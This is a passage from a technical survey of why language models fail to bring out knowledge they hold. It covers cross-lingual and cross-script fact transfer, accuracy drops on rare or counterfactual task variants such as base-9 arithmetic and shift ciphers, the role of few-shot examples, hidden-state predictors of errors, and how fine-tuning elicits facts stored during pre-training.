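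Transfer depended heavily on script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) found the same pattern in five reasoning models. After they adjusted for each model's reading comprehension in the language of the question, a shared script raised accuracy by 12 points on ECLeKTic and 13 on a similar benchmark, MultiLoKo. Once they accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages were related, or even the same.

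Part of this effect may come from the questions, since a rare name can have several plausible spellings in another script. ECLeKTic also assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means little or no training text in that language. If a model's training data included a German travel site that described the Sarwadharma inscription, its correct answer in German would not be transfer.

### Removing the facts from one language

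In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoided this assumption by editing the training data. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its pre-training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, which shares no letters with English. They tested 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, the model scored five possible answers in Persian sentences written by a native speaker. The wrong answers were close to the right one, so a vague association with a region or profession would not be enough to choose correctly.

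In the main experiment, the researchers deleted every Persian sentence that contained any form of the subject's name. This removed 8.5% of the Persian text. They also trained several comparison models:

| Training data | Persian accuracy, all facts | Facts right in English (transfer score) | Facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Persian only | 35.0 | 39.0 | 33.0 |
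| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| English, then Persian without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| English, then Persian without the subject's name | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| English, then Persian without random other sentences | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

When only the sentences that named both subject and answer were deleted, the model still got right in Persian 30.1% of the facts it missed in English, perhaps because it picked up the connection from neighbouring sentences. Removing a similar amount of text at random left accuracy unchanged, so the amount deleted did not matter by itself.

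The English-only model never trained on Persian, yet it chose the right answer 26.0% of the time. Oji and colleagues treat this figure, not the 20% expected from random guessing, as the empirical floor. The main model's transfer score of 39.9% is well above it, but this doesn't mean that 39.9% of the English facts transferred. Suppose the model gets facts that did not transfer right as often as it gets the facts it missed in English, 24.4% of the time. The share that transferred is then

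$$\frac{39.9 - 24.4}{100 - 24.4} \approx 21\%.$$

This rough estimate would be too low if the model guessed many of its correct English answers, and too high if the facts it got right in English were also easier to guess in Persian. Oji and colleagues argue against the second possibility. The main model's accuracy in Persian was 15.5 points higher on facts it got right in English than on facts it got wrong, compared with a gap of 3.4 points for the English-only model.

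However, a model that can't read Persian also can't use hints in a Persian sentence, so it is a weak control for easy questions. The Persian-only model had no English knowledge to transfer, yet it had a transfer score of 39.0% and a gap of 6 points. Its training text did include the facts, so it isn't a clean control either. A model trained only on the Persian text without the subjects' names would be a better control, but the study did not include one. The experiment still gives good evidence of some transfer, but the amount is uncertain.

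Facts transferred much more often when their subjects were common in the English text. The transfer score was very low for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46–51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. It was 25.0% for facts about Persian subjects and 41.5% for other facts, but the model got only about 24 of the Persian facts right in English, so the 25.0% represents roughly six correct answers.

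Deleting every mention of a subject also means that the model is never trained on the name in Persian script, so it may have learned where Einstein died but be unable to identify him from the Persian spelling. Oji and colleagues tested this by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that kept the name. Compared with the main experiment, accuracy fell to 28.0% on the usual test sentences but rose by 2.9 points in a question-and-answer format. The effect of a familiar name remains unclear.

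### How languages separate during training

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied why transfer fails by training models of about 2 million parameters from scratch on two artificial languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates about where and when people were born or died. The two languages' templates shared no words, but names, cities and years were spelled the same in both. Some facts appeared in the training data in both languages (*parallel* facts), and the rest appeared in only one.

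The models recalled facts more than 99% of the time in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the training data. Early in training, the models that later transferred poorly went through a phase in which their hidden states grouped sentences by language instead of meaning. The hidden state for a sentence about a birth in Bern was more similar to those for other sentences in the same language than to one for a birth in Bern in the other language. Models that transferred well developed *unified* representations, in which a fact had similar hidden states in both languages.

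Blum and colleagues attribute the separation to two properties of the data. A language is *informative* if it helps predict the answer. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often, so a model can reduce its loss by learning this association before it has learned where anyone was born. A language is *extractable* if it is easy to identify, as Greek is from its alphabet. When both are true, the model learns to tell the languages apart early and builds its representations around the difference.

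They tested each property separately. To change informativeness, they added the same new facts to two copies of a dataset. The additions made each city and year equally common in both languages in one copy and worsened the existing imbalance in the other. Transfer was better in the balanced copy, even with no parallel facts.

When the model read single characters instead of whole words, the language was harder to identify and transfer improved. Putting one language in capitals made it easy to identify again, and transfer got worse. This second comparison used the same tokenizer and the same facts, so it is good evidence that ease of identification affects transfer.

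They also defined a *language unification score*. If $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of hidden states for one fact in the two languages, the score averages over parallel facts:

$$U = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\frac{\operatorname{sim}(X,Y)}{\operatorname{sim}(X,X)}\right],$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity between two sets. A score near 1 means that changing the language makes little difference to the hidden states. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. That doesn't show that unified representations cause transfer, because the runs differed in their share of parallel facts, which also correlated strongly with accuracy. But the score has a practical use. It picked out the best training runs about as well as a small cross-lingual test set did.

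This account may explain why script matters so much in large models, and it suggests balancing the content of the training text across languages or making the languages look more alike. *Scripts Through Time* (2026) surveys *transliteration*, which does the latter by rewriting text in a common script so that related words share tokens. The artificial languages leave out part of the problem, though, because names were spelled the same in all of them. A model trained on Persian text about Einstein must also connect two spellings of his name.

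### Missing facts or unsteady answers

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that the model usually has the right answer in the target language but gives it less consistently, whereas separate representations suggest that the fact may be unavailable in that language. Their example is the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi but often gave other years in Hebrew.

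In their model of the problem, a vector $z$ holds the scores of the possible answers in the source language. With probability $\pi$, the target language uses the same scores but with a smaller multiplier, which spreads the answers out:

$$p_{\text{source}} = \operatorname{softmax}(\alpha_s z), \qquad p_{\text{target}} = \operatorname{softmax}(\alpha_t z), \qquad \alpha_t < \alpha_s.$$

Otherwise, the model scores the answers differently in the target language and ranks a different one first. Combining many responses should make the answers in the two languages agree in the first case but not in the second. With ten responses per question, the researchers estimated $\pi$ at about 0.9 on ECLeKTic. Combining responses raised transfer scores by up to 12 points.

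The gain is real, but 0.9 is probably too high. The researchers calculated this figure by converting the answers to vectors and averaging them over all eleven target languages, so correct answers in Italian and French could hide consistent errors in Japanese. An average can also look right when the most likely answer is wrong. Gemini's sampled answers to the Kreeda Bharti question averaged 1991.7, but when the researchers turned off random sampling, Gemini always answered 1986. They attribute this to a side effect of that setting.

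Both explanations can be true at the same time. If two languages only partly share a representation, the correct answer may get some support in the target language, but not always enough for the model to produce it.

### Changing the language of the question or the reasoning

Translating a question into English, a common remedy, can lower a model's accuracy. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, translated multiple-choice questions about local knowledge from Chinese, Korean and Arabic into English. All four of their main models did worse on the translated Chinese and Korean questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fell from 78.1% to 67.6% on the Korean ones. Two of the four models did better on the Arabic questions in English.

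Telling Gemini to "think in Korean" and answer in English raised its score on the translated questions to only 69.3%. Machine translation may have damaged some questions, and changing the reasoning language would not fix them.

In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had models work through ECLeKTic questions in different languages before answering in the original one. The table gives plain accuracy, so the figures aren't comparable with the benchmark's official scores.

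| Method | One attempt | Best answer selected from 13 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer in the question's language | 38.4% | |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 44.6% | 50.6% |
| Reasoning in English | 47.6% | |
| Reasoning in the source language, named in the prompt | 51.0% | |
| Reasoning in a language the model chooses | 53.1% | 59.3% |

Using English helped on ECLeKTic but hurt in Kang and Kim's test, probably because of the language the questions were originally in. Kang and Kim's questions were already in the language that best documents the facts, so translation moved them away from it, whereas most ECLeKTic questions were originally in a different one.

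In the most successful method, the model first inferred where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in. Asked in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied law, the model incorrectly answered the University of Buenos Aires when it reasoned in English. When it chose the language itself, it reasoned in Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata. This method did slightly better than naming the source language for the model, though the difference may be chance. It is also more practical because the user doesn't need to know the source language.

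Repeated attempts in the question's own language gave more than half of the total gain, as Piratla and colleagues would predict. Changing the language added almost nine more points, so inconsistency isn't the whole problem. Changing the language also helped on a second benchmark, whose facts have Wikipedia coverage in every language tested: accuracy rose from 54.6% with immediate answers to 70.4% with a language the model chose. An improvement after switching languages therefore doesn't prove that the fact was missing from the original language.

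For questions that cross scripts, the user can also supply the name in its original spelling. Bandarkar and colleagues inserted it at the start of the models' reasoning. In three models, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. For the largest Qwen3 model they tested, this narrowed the gap between the two kinds of question from 6.6 points to 4.1. They also fine-tuned two models to consider alternative spellings before answering, but the gains were small. The smaller Qwen3 model's score on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%.

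## Testing zero-shot and few-shot performance on shifted tasks

A model can also succeed on common versions of a task and fail on rare ones. In 2023, GPT-4 could usually decode a message in which every letter had moved one or three places along the alphabet. It almost always failed when the letters had moved two places, although the method is the same.

A model that can't name a band's first venue may lack the fact. But the instructions for decoding a message fit in a sentence or two, so a tester can put everything the model needs in the prompt. If the model still does much worse on an unfamiliar version of the task than on a familiar one, missing information isn't the reason.

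### Changing the content or the rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function

$$y = f_w(x),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the answer and $w$ the conditions that the task assumes. In ordinary addition, $x$ is a pair of numbers and $w$ includes the assumption that they are in base 10. A tester can keep the conditions and choose an unusual input, such as numbers that rarely appear in text. Or the tester can keep the input and change the conditions, for instance by asking for the sum in base 9. Wu and colleagues call tasks with changed conditions *counterfactual*.

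Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8. If the digits in a column, plus any carry, add up to $s$, in base $b$ we write $s \bmod b$ and carry $\lfloor s/b \rfloor$. In 25 + 46, the right-hand column adds to eleven. In base 10 we write 1 and carry 1, which gives 71, and in base 9 we write 2 and carry 1, which gives 72. A model with a general method for addition would only have to change $b$.

A wrong answer could still mean that the model misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question that depends on the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20).

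The two versions should also be equally hard, which is easier to arrange with ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a test built on *shift ciphers*, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". The tester can change the rule by using a different shift, or change the content by encoding nonsense words. Decoding takes the same steps in every case, and the model can't guess the rest of a nonsense word from its first few letters.

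### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, kept the rules of arithmetic and varied the numbers. They tested GPT-J and two smaller models whose training corpus is public, so they could count how often each number appeared in it. For each task, they ranked the numbers by frequency and calculated a performance gap:

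$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most frequent } 10\% - \text{accuracy on the least frequent } 10\%.$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was frequent in the training corpus than when it was infrequent. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the infrequent numbers had appeared in the corpus millions of times.

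When the researchers instead ranked problems by how often the first number appeared near the answer, the gap for multiplication grew to 89.9 points. We would expect this if the model had stored some products as facts and could not work out the others.

However, frequent numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than frequency. This objection applies less to 23 and 24, where the model's accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24, the more frequent number.

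GPT-J did much better at converting decades to years. With eight examples, it was almost perfect, and the gap between common and rare numbers nearly vanished. That conversion only requires adding a zero, which works for any whole number. Frequency seems to matter less once a model can reliably apply a general rule.

The most extensive evidence on frequency comes from models that connect images with text. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 such models and counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of fish or flower, appeared in their training data. Ten of the models were versions of CLIP, which matches images with captions and can sort images into categories without further training on them. If $n$ is the number of training examples that contain a concept, accuracy followed a trend of the form

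$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n.$$

On such a trend, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 brings the same improvement as going from 100 to 1,000.

Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data contains images that closely resemble the test images. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar examples from a dataset of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Overall performance changed drastically, but a concept's frequency in the training data still predicted how well the model handled it.

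Kandpal and colleagues found a similar rise for facts in a language model. It is less clear that the trend applies to language skills, because a user can explain a rare task in the prompt. By contrast, CLIP can't learn what a rare fish looks like from an explanation of how to recognise fish.

### The pull of the familiar version

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared common tasks with rare versions that are about equally hard. They told the models exactly which version to use. GPT-4's results were:

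| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$ | 33% | $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$ | 0% |
| Write a sentence in a play language | Pig Latin, ending "-ay" | 39% | Invented version, ending "-uv" | 13% |

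On shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored at least 50% for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and below 3% for each of the other 22. A shift of 13 requires more counting than a shift of 2, so difficulty can't explain the pattern.

The content of the message mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences but only 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. Bayes' rule suggests why. For a coded message $x$ and a possible solution $y$,

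$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) + \text{constant}.$$

The term $p(x \mid y)$ measures how well the solution fits the code, and $p(y)$ measures how common the solution is as a sentence. If a model applies the cipher exactly, only one solution fits, and it doesn't matter how common that sentence is. If the model is unsure of the cipher, many solutions seem to fit about equally well, and it chooses the most common one. GPT-4's mistakes were consistent with this. Given a message with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

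Wu and colleagues found large drops in performance across 11 tasks with changed rules. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it wrote out a chain of thought. The last column gives its score on simpler questions that tested whether it understood the new rule.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Understood the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
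| Predict a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Give the positions of three objects in a room | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess score is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Misunderstanding the task can't explain most of these drops. A two-digit sum in base 9, for instance, has two columns, so if GPT-4 had handled each column as reliably as it answered the simpler questions, it would have got about 81% of the sums right.

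The changed tasks may be somewhat harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. But when GPT-4 answered immediately, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, compared with 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while 9 and 11 are closer to the usual base 10, so how often a rule appeared in the training data mattered more than how far it departed from the usual one.

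Chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably improve GPT-4's accuracy. It raised accuracy in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowered it in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%.

### Results for reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length have closed much of this gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated five of the comparisons with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. For example, it formed words from second letters 99.9% of the time and from first letters 100% of the time.

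Scores this high may mean the test is too easy to show a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They asked the model to sort words that all began with "i", and it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also had it decode less ordinary messages, and it did better when the letters were shifted by 13 than by 12. Across the cipher tests, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

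The model also generated far more hidden reasoning for the rare version of two tasks, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both.

Explicit instructions can supply some of those steps. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a model writes general instructions for a task before solving it. On shift ciphers, the instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet.

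Reasoning can also lead a model to solve the familiar version of a problem instead of the one it was given. In the classic puzzle *Fibonacci's rabbits*, a pair of rabbits keeps breeding. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without reasoning training gave the right answer. A reasoning model treated the condition as trivial and the infertility as temporary, then calculated the usual growth. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 models were nearly perfect on well-known logic puzzles but did much worse on slightly altered ones. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

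More recent tests suggest that models can read an altered fact correctly but fail to use it consistently over several steps. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compares models' answers about ordinary data tables with their answers about tables whose values contradict the real world. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy was no lower on the contradictory tables when it only had to read one cell. It was 10.1 points lower on questions at the next level of difficulty and 18.9 points lower at the hardest level, falling from 77.0% to 58.1%.

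These drops have two possible causes. The model may have answered from remembered facts instead of the altered values, or it may have used its memory as a shortcut on the ordinary tables and lost that help on the altered ones. A tester can distinguish the two by checking what share of the wrong answers would be right in the real world. A high share would point to the first cause.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar drop, from 74.8% to 41.2%, when questions contained a new premise that contradicted known facts. The paper attributes the drop to recitation, based partly on the model's written reasoning.

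Some tests of "what if" reasoning add a harder step as well as an unfamiliar premise. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect at predicting what a program would do after a change, but got fewer than half of the counterfactual questions right, which also require working backwards from what happened to the conditions that caused it. The drop may come from this extra step rather than from unfamiliarity.

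*CTE-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict a software service's behavior after a change to it. In a small, preliminary test, turning reasoning on helped DeepSeek V4-Flash predict the steps at which a delayed effect of the change should appear. It predicted 20 of 37 such steps correctly without reasoning and 29 with it.

On open-ended questions in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 strayed from the premise 14.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All six models in that test did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable laws often determine the consequences. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or its successors, so they can't show how large the problem is in the newest models.

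### What few-shot examples contribute

Examples in the prompt might teach a model a new task, or they might only indicate which of its existing skills to use. We can write the second possibility as

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D),$$

where $D$ is the set of examples and $t$ ranges over the tasks the model learned in training. The examples change the probability of each task, $p(t \mid D)$, but not the model's ability to do any of them. If the required task isn't among those the model learned, more examples won't help.

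In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models 16 examples per task, for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0–5 points, and the models still did better than with no examples. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered accuracy more, by 3 to 16 points.

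Random labels are a weak test on their own, because with two possible labels about half will be right by chance. Min and colleagues therefore also made every label wrong. GPT-J's accuracy on classification tasks fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples. The models apparently used the examples mainly to recognise the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. Judging reviews is common enough in training text that the models may have had little left to learn about it.

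A model can also have a skill that solved examples fail to elicit. Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#" in addition problems and gave GPT-J 16 solved examples. It answered 26.2% of the problems correctly, compared with 88.6% when the question used the word "plus".

GPT-4's results in unusual number bases are harder to explain by selection alone. In this test, Wu and colleagues gave the model examples that included the reasoning as well as the answer.

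| Examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% |

In base 8, one example was nearly enough, which fits the idea that GPT-4 already had the skill and only needed a cue. In base 9, accuracy rose gradually across 16 examples, so the model seems to have learned something about the procedure from the prompt, perhaps by adapting steps it already used in other bases.

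When examples come from a different distribution, their effect depends on how different they are. In *DECODINGTRUST*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 examples from other subject areas. GPT-4 became more accurate with examples from nearby areas and less accurate with examples from distant ones, while GPT-3.5 got worse in every case. If no closely matching examples are available, it is worth testing the instruction alone before adding more distant ones.

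### Evidence of robustness

Pre-training has made models considerably more robust. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020 that pre-trained transformers lost less accuracy on shifted text than earlier kinds of network. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 performed better than GPT-3.5 on text in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, and more often answered that it did not know about events after its training.

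The studies of changed rules also show evidence of general skill. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored above chance on most of the changed tasks. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can both reason and recite, and that ordinary benchmarks are still informative about performance on unfamiliar versions.

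AI models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The solutions can't have been in the training data, so memorised answers don't explain these successes. But the problems followed the usual rules of mathematics and the models could reason at length, so the successes are weaker evidence about how well models answer immediately or handle tasks that break a familiar rule.

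Even capable models can make errors when the input changes slightly. *At the Edge of Understanding* added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Each affected word contained one error.

| Model | No typing errors | Errors in 5% of words | Growth in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 41% |
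| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 55% |

Typing errors lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking-nano, by far fewer percentage points than Llama's. But compared with clean text, both models' mistakes increased by about the same proportion. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typing errors.

Some of the drop may be unavoidable, since a typing error in a number or a chemical name can change the question. Some may also come from altering questions the models had memorised. The researchers repeated the test on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions from training data, and the drops were similar but somewhat smaller.

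### Predicting a failure from inside the model

Users can judge which answers to distrust by the model's confidence, measured as the probability it gives each answer, but this can become less reliable when the input is unfamiliar. Researchers have therefore looked in the model's hidden states for signs that an answer may be wrong.

*At the Edge of Understanding* uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Unfamiliar inputs should need more features, activate rarer ones, or be harder to rebuild. For a hidden state $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$, the researchers combine these signs in an *energy score*:

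$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the typical reconstruction error on training text, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples that activate it. Rarely active features add more to the score.

In a small model trained only on clean stories, hidden states activated nearly 30% more features when every word contained a typo. With typos in half of the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. In Llama, the number of active features increased as accuracy on MMLU fell. But these results are averages over many texts. They show that the method detects unfamiliar text, not that it can predict which questions the model will get wrong.

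The researchers also fine-tuned Llama so that its features for error-filled speech transcripts were more like those for clean text. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. Accuracy on clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap between the two narrowed by only about one point. Most of the gain therefore came from the model getting better at the task in general, rather than from it handling unfamiliar text better.

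In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) directly predicted whether individual answers were correct. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had worked out the steps another model takes to reach the answer. Huang and colleagues searched Llama 3 8B's hidden states for the part that carries the result of comparing the price with the limits.

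Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, is a form of patching. It copies this part of the hidden state from a new prompt into several older prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model is using its normal method on the new prompt, the copied part should control the answer in the older prompts too. In the simplest case, with $k$ older prompts, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\text{patched answer}_i = \text{answer to the new prompt}\,\right].$$

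A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way, which makes the answer less trustworthy.

The table shows how well three methods separated correct from incorrect answers on the price task. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Different currency format |
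|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar prompts but failed to transfer to the new format. It had probably learned signals that accompanied correct answers without helping to produce them. Counterfactual simulation depends on a part of the hidden state that affects the answer, and it was the best method in eight of ten tests with shifted inputs. On a fact-recall task, it scored 0.931 when the researchers changed the few-shot examples, while the best confidence measure scored 0.739. When they changed the language, the difference was much smaller, at 0.939 and 0.908.

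The method requires a known mechanism to look for and a new run of the model for every older prompt. It had less of an advantage on MMLU, whose questions have little in common apart from their multiple-choice format.

The test sets also contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. On the price task, accuracy in the new currency format was still 91%. At that accuracy, a warning system that caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers would catch about seven errors and raise about 18 false alarms in every 100 answers.

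## Fine-tuning a model to bring out what it already knows

When a model holds a fact but doesn't produce it when asked, an obvious fix is to fine-tune the model on questions and answers. Nobody can write a question for every fact, so this is useful only if training on some facts improves answers about the rest. Whether it does depends largely on how the pre-training text presented those other facts.

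### Questions about half the people

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li pre-trained small models only on their 100,000 invented biographies. In the basic version, every biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in the same order. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on six questions about each of 50,000 people, such as which university Anya Briar Forger attended, and tested them on the same questions about the other 50,000. The pre-training data included the second group's biographies, but the fine-tuning data included no questions about them. Nearly all the attributes were random, so the second group's answers could not be inferred from the first group's.

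With one biography per person, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly and answer nearly every question about the first group, but it averaged only 9.7% on the second group. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which the model got right 33% of the time and which always came directly after the name. A larger model that had read each biography 1,350 times also failed, whatever the fine-tuning settings.

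The researchers then varied the biographies while keeping the model and the amount of training the same. The last column of the table comes from a probe, explained below.

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly | Birth city readable before the first attribute |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| One, shuffled sentences | 4.4% | 19.2% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 41% | 44.6% |
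| Five, same sentences, shuffled each time | 70% | 58.0% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% | 100% |

### Where the model keeps an attribute

To find out what the variety had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the model's last layer. They placed the probes just before each attribute in a biography and checked how early in the text the probes could predict an attribute such as the employer.

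With one biography in a fixed order, the probe scored nearly 100% on the employer at the word directly before it, but only about 2%, close to guessing, at earlier words. The model had apparently learned to predict Anya's employer from all the preceding text, including her birth date and university. A question that contains only her name doesn't supply those cues. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probes could read all six attributes before the text stated any of them.

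The training loss explains the difference. If the employer always comes fifth, the model can lower its loss by using any combination of the earlier details. If the employer sometimes comes right after the name, the model has to predict it from the name alone in those cases.

The 19.2% for a single shuffled biography doesn't show that the model had begun to do this. The birth city comes first in about a sixth of shuffled biographies, which puts the probe directly before it. Those cases and lucky guesses together account for about 19%.

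A second probe read the attributes from an input that contained only the person's name. Its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions across all versions of the data. This is a correlation, but together with the results for different orders, it supports the inference that question training teaches the model to look up an attribute in its representation of the name, which works only if pre-training put the attribute there. Otherwise, the model can fit the training questions only by memorising their answers.

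Training a model to fill in hidden words doesn't guarantee that either. A BERT-style model did well on birth dates and majors but badly on most other attributes. When training hid the city in "Bellevue, WA", the model could guess it from the state beside it instead of from the person's name.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a similar problem in three pre-trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They taught the models 10,000 invented biographies, either before the questions or mixed in with them. Mixing improved accuracy on people without training questions by more than 38 percentage points, although both methods stored the biographies successfully. The researchers trained a probe to read answers from the hidden states that questions produce, then also applied it to the hidden states that biographies produce. If its accuracies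 are $A_{\text{question}}$ and $A_{\text{text}}$, the share of stored facts that the questions fail to reach is

$$\frac{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{question}}}{A_{\text{text}}}.$$

This share was high when the biographies came first and low when the two were mixed. Zhang and colleagues call this causal evidence, but a probe only reads hidden states. The patching test by Jang and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence for the same idea.

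When Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed questions about the first group into pre-training, accuracy on the second group reached 86.6% with just one biography per person. The model learned the first group's attributes from the questions before it memorised the biographies, which may have led it to attach attributes to names from the start.

### Why well-documented people help the others

Most real people don't have five varied biographies in a training corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to a dataset in which everyone else had a single shuffled one. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Adding the celebrities raised accuracy on the other people from 4.4% to 86.8%, although those people's biographies hadn't changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to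 76.3%.

The probes showed that the model now attached the other people's attributes more directly to their names. It had apparently learned to store facts this way from the celebrities' biographies and did the same for the others. The benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrity biographies didn't solve the problem.

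This helps explain why question training works on commercial models even for facts that few documents mention. But it also suggests a risk for a company whose internal documents all follow one template that is rare elsewhere. If the model has seen no varied examples of that kind of record, question training may bring out very little of what it learned from those documents.

### How task training can reduce transfer

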